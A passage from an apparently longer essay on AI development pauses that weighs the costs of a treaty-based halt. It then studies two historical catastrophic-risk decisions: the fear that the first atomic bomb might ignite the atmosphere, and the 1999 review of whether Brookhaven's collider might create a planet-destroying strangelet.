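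Even a good agreement would have drawbacks. People would wait longer for cures, and for help with dangers from existing AI and other sources. The economy might suffer, and a poorer, more pessimistic world might be more prone to conflict. Any agreement with inspections also gives governments some extra power, which Bostrom fears could push the world towards totalitarianism. These drawbacks grow with time, so they are much more serious for a halt of several decades than for a pause of two years.

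Secret programmes are a more fundamental problem. The calculation above shows that detection need not be perfect, but it must come before the cheat succeeds. Inspectors may also falsely accuse an honest country. If the chance of this were 5% each year, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years. Bostrom warns that such accusations could cause conflict, so an agreement needs a way to investigate suspicions before anyone retaliates. If it ever became possible to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, no tolerable system of inspection could prevent it, and a lasting ban would fail.

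Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. In his example with a 20% starting risk, a pause of the best length raises the life expectancy of people now alive from 1,120 years to 1,169, while a permanent ban would lower it to 40. A pause would therefore be worse for them than an immediate launch if it had more than about a 4% chance of becoming permanent. With a 50% starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best pause lasts about seven years, and they could accept up to a 35% chance of it becoming permanent.

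An expiry date would make a pause less likely to become a permanent ban, since supporters would have to win the argument again to extend it. But every country would know when to be ready, and one that prepares in secret could begin the next race well ahead. Ending the pause when researchers meet a safety standard avoids that problem, but somebody has to decide whether they have met it, and a government that benefits from the pause may never agree that they have. A compromise is to let the pause expire unless several rival governments vote to renew it, and to keep inspecting data centres after it ends.

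## Two test cases: the first atomic bomb and the particle collider

Nobody can yet check most of the forecasts in the dispute over AI. Two older decisions are easier to judge because we know how they turned out. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb mainly for fear that Germany would build one first, and its physicists worried for a time that the bomb might burn up the atmosphere. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory had to answer a claim that its new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The collider wouldn't treat a disease or help beat a rival, so its defenders couldn't use either of those arguments for accepting a catastrophic risk.

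### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an ordinary atomic bomb would make light atoms fuse and release far more energy. He also asked what that heat would do to the air.

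Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but at very high temperatures they move fast enough to collide and fuse. In the reaction that worried the physicists most, two nitrogen nuclei form a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, and release millions of times as much energy as atoms do when they burn. The helium nucleus heats the nuclei around it. If hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

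In a secret report of August 1946, LA-602, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In the main step, described in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. A reaction can't keep going if the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, called the "safety factor" in the report, is above 1. The three physicists found it was above 1 at every temperature.

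The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, so fusion would replace about 62% of the energy the air was losing. That is a thin margin with life on Earth at stake, but the report's assumptions were deliberately chosen to exaggerate the danger. One was that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, later measurements suggest that fusion is at most half as likely as the report assumed, which alone would raise the lowest safety factor to about 3.2.

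Also, the margin is that thin only at temperatures of tens of billions of degrees. Bethe (1946) put the air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, much cooler than the centre of the Sun. To start the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to the dangerous temperature, but the first bomb released only about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed.

### What the physicists knew before the test

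The first test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, a year before LA-602. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the science journalist John Horgan reproduces his 1991 interview with Bethe. Bethe says that he worked on the problem in 1942, found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. He says that at Trinity he worried only that the bomb might not go off.

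The written record from before the test is thinner. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein says on Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he has seen only a reference to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke say scientists at Oak Ridge first did so in the 1950s. Even LA-602 ends by leaving open a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and calls for further work.

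Bethe wrote in 1976 that igniting the air was "simply impossible". He was right about nitrogen, but the people at Trinity also had to consider whether they had made a mistake. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that their reasoning contained a serious error, and one chance in 100 that the air would ignite in that case. The risk would then have been one in 100,000, however reassuring the calculation was. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about colliders in 2010.

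Weapon designers did make serious errors. In 1954 they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and a hydrogen bomb expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15. The argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was safer than that design calculation, because it would fail only if several independent premises were all wrong. It has also survived repeated checks. Teller had another group redo it in 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test. In 1979 physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

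The story now appears in arguments about AI. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who commented on the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, said that the Manhattan Project had thought the bomb might ignite the atmosphere but went ahead with the test anyway. This account is misleading because the leading theorists had concluded before the test that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

### Three in a million

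In 1942 Oppenheimer took Teller's question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the meeting to 1943, but 1942 fits better with Bethe's account.) Compton recalled in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that they agreed nobody should make the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled out exploding the air or the sea. He thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

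The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 magazine article that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. He reportedly said the calculated risk was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

There are several reasons to doubt this. LA-602 gives a safety factor, not a probability, and nobody has produced a wartime calculation of one. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word. If some of it did not, the remark about the Nazis is better supported than the number. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times as strict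 as three in a million.

Bethe's account may not be fully reliable either. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes a comment by Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down how much it had worried people. *Time* quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than calling it impossible.

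If Compton did set such a limit, it implies a view about how much worse extinction would be than Nazi rule. Suppose abandoning the bomb would have made a Nazi victory ten percentage points more likely. By expected value, three in a million is then the right limit only if extinction would be about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. Someone who cares about future generations could defend that figure, or a much larger one. But the Nazis had already lost by the time of the test, so this comparison could no longer justify the risk, and there is no sign that anyone revised the limit.

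### The enemy who wasn't building a bomb

The Americans and British had good reasons to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. According to HistoryNet, Germany was known to have started its uranium research two years before the United States, and it quickly repaired a bombed Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which was used in one type of reactor. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was working for the German government. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) traces the American project to a 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to act before Germany did.

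But Germany wasn't racing to build a bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built anything like the American factories. According to Nautilus, German scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and Germany put the money into rockets instead. The first premise of the rival argument, that the enemy would complete the project anyway, was therefore false while the Americans spent most of the roughly $2 billion their bomb cost.

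The Allies had no easy way to know this. Preston (2017) describes analysts piecing together fragments from many sources, none of which could settle the matter, and says that fear of the worst case drove the Allies on. It would be unfair to call the 1942 decision irrational just because its main premise turned out to be wrong.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where Germany had placed several nuclear physicists at the university. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) describes agents pulling unburned scraps of scientific papers out of a stove chimney. The physicist they most wanted, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away, but he had left his papers and letters behind.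 Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

In another post on Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein points out that one can know such a thing with more or less certainty. Preston thinks the Allies remained unsure until shortly before Germany surrendered. Papers from one university couldn't rule out a secret project somewhere else, so a cautious government could reasonably have kept going through the winter. After the surrender in May 1945, it could no longer cite a German bomb as a reason for continuing.

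The Strasbourg evidence didn't change the American programme, though Alsos was useful in other ways, such as keeping German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet Union. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that the United States wouldn't need to use its own bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

### One man leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. He had started work on the bomb in 1939 because he thought the Allies could deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb only if they had one too. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he left by the end of the year. People usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

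In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that Groves had already shocked him in March 1944 by saying over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat's recollection, forty years later, is the only evidence of this remark. He also had a personal reason to go back to Europe, because his wife was trapped in Poland. He gave his colleagues this reason, and security officers had made him promise not to tell them the real reason.

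His departure didn't stop the bomb. Jonathan Glover would have asked whether it might have encouraged others to leave. But the promise of silence kept others from learning of his example, which removed one of the few ways a single resignation could have mattered.

Rotblat thought those who stayed did so mostly out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, later said he couldn't understand why he hadn't left when Germany was defeated. In a passage reprinted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), he compares himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing.

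### Reasons that lapsed and reasons that remained

In *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, Klare (2025) says that the leaders of Los Alamos sped up their work after Germany's defeat, even though their original motive was gone. They still had several other reasons to continue.

| Reason for building the bomb | After Germany surrendered |
|---|---|
| To deter Germany or beat it to the bomb | No longer applied |
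| To end the war with Japan sooner | Still applied, and became the main public justification |
| To gain an advantage over the Soviet Union | Still applied, and grew more important |
| To see whether it would work | Still applied |

The committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target in 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Officials therefore did not invent Japan as an excuse in May 1945. But many of the scientists had joined for a different reason. Karl Compton, a physicist and Arthur's brother, told reporters in 1946 that fear of a German bomb had been their chief motive, and that many of his scientific friends hated the idea of using the bomb on Japan. *Fear of War*, a New Zealand newspaper report, records his remarks.

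The case for using the bomb on Japan is closer to the treatment argument than the rival argument, because Japan was not about to build a bomb. The danger in doing nothing was that the war would go on, perhaps with an invasion that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone who makes this case has to show that using the bomb was a better way to end the war than any alternative, including a demonstration on an empty site, a continued blockade or an offer to let Japan keep its emperor.

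In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb. Another group, including Arthur Compton and Oppenheimer, advised immediate military use instead, according to CERN Courier. Hillaby (1956), reviewing Compton's memoir, reports Compton's view that the emperor would have surrendered if he could, but that fanatics would have fought on.

The reason concerning the Soviet Union was the rival argument applied to a second rival. CERN Courier says that Churchill and James Byrnes, soon to be the American secretary of state, wanted the political advantage that sole possession of the bomb would bring. The Soviet Union had only a small programme until Hiroshima, so the bomb probably helped to create this rival, though it had not provoked the first.

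All these disputes were about how to use the bomb. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it, and that when something is "technically sweet" people do it first and argue about it afterwards. He had forgotten Rotblat, or perhaps never knew why Rotblat left. But he seems to have been right that the project held no formal review of whether to finish the bomb once Germany was out of the war.

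### The collider at Brookhaven

Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to study how matter behaved just after the Big Bang. In 1999, the year before experiments began, letters to a magazine and then newspaper stories raised the possibility that it would destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to investigate.

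The danger that received the most attention was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract an ordinary nucleus, convert it into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. The four physicists thought each step unlikely, and argued that the collisions were far too hot for a strangelet to form and survive.

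In case the theory was wrong, they looked for evidence in nature. Fast nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. The comparison is imperfect because debris from those impacts moves quickly through the Moon, so a strangelet might break up before it could do any harm, while debris from a collider can be almost at rest. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered collisions between nuclei in open space, which could produce slow strangelets. If strangelets were dangerous, some of these would have fallen into stars and blown them up, and astronomers would have seen the explosions.

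The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as a commenter on Wellerstein's post explains. Anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped such disasters, however common they were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by using the Earth's age. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed quite late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

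### Kent's objection

The CERN physicists put the chance of a strangelet disaster at less than one in 50 million, and considered that reassuring. The Brookhaven group's most cautious bound was weaker, at about one in 100,000. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about six billion.

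| Bound | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CERN physicists' main bound | less than 1 in 50 million | up to 120 |
| Brookhaven group's most cautious bound | less than 1 in 100,000 | up to 60,000 |

No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent compared the bounds on the collider's risk with the rules for protecting the public from radiation, and calculated that to meet the same standard, the risk could be no more than about one in a million billion a year, even without counting future generations.

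The obvious reply is that an average of 120 deaths was the physicists' upper bound, not their estimate. Astronomical evidence alone couldn't exclude a risk that high, but their theoretical arguments made the real risk look far smaller. This is a good reason to believe that the collider was safe, but it doesn't show that the bounds were reassuring by themselves, which was the claim Kent criticized. The Brookhaven group dropped that claim and, in its published paper, left it to others to say what risk would be acceptable.

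A defender of the collider could also point to benefits. If only the remaining years of living people count, and they have 40 left on average, even a small benefit can justify these risks. Research that lengthened the average life by 25 seconds would make up for a risk of one in 50 million, and an hour would make up for about three in a million, Compton's reported limit. But nobody could promise even 25 seconds from colliding gold nuclei. The experiment would also have been just as informative a few years later, so the laboratory had little to lose by waiting and no excuse for skipping any useful check.

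### Who set the limits, and when

In neither case does anyone seem to have publicly stated and justified an acceptable level of risk before the calculations began. Compton's number, if it was his, became public fourteen years after the test. The collider physicists calculated how low they could show the risk to be, and then had to decide whether that was low enough. Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable limits well in advance and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. Busza, who helped write Brookhaven's safety review, also led one of the collider's experiments.

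The physicists who built the bomb consulted hardly anyone about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Another commenter on Wellerstein's post cites Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, which finds no evidence that they told American civilian leaders about it. Hitler, by contrast, did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that Heisenberg wouldn't say for certain that a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted", though that wasn't why Germany gave up on the bomb.

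Wartime secrecy explains much of the American silence, but it no longer applied in the same way in 1946, when the navy planned to explode a bomb under water. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it discovered that the safety argument was flimsy. His letter reached Groves. Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted LA-602, which appeared a few months later, but has found no proof.

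At Brookhaven, people outside the laboratory pressed physicists on whether the collider could cause a catastrophe. One of Wellerstein's readers recalls that physicists resisted the question until it became embarrassing, then gave sensible answers. The laboratory published its review before the collider started, so critics such as Kent could find its weaknesses, whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check its assessment of the atomic bomb in 1945.

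Brookhaven later upgraded the collider and ran it in ways the 1999 review hadn't covered. In 2014 two American law professors, Eric Johnson and Michael Baram, called for a new and independent review. The physics probably gave little cause for worry, but they were asking for a fixed occasion to check whether the original reasons for going ahead still held, and the Manhattan Project never had one.
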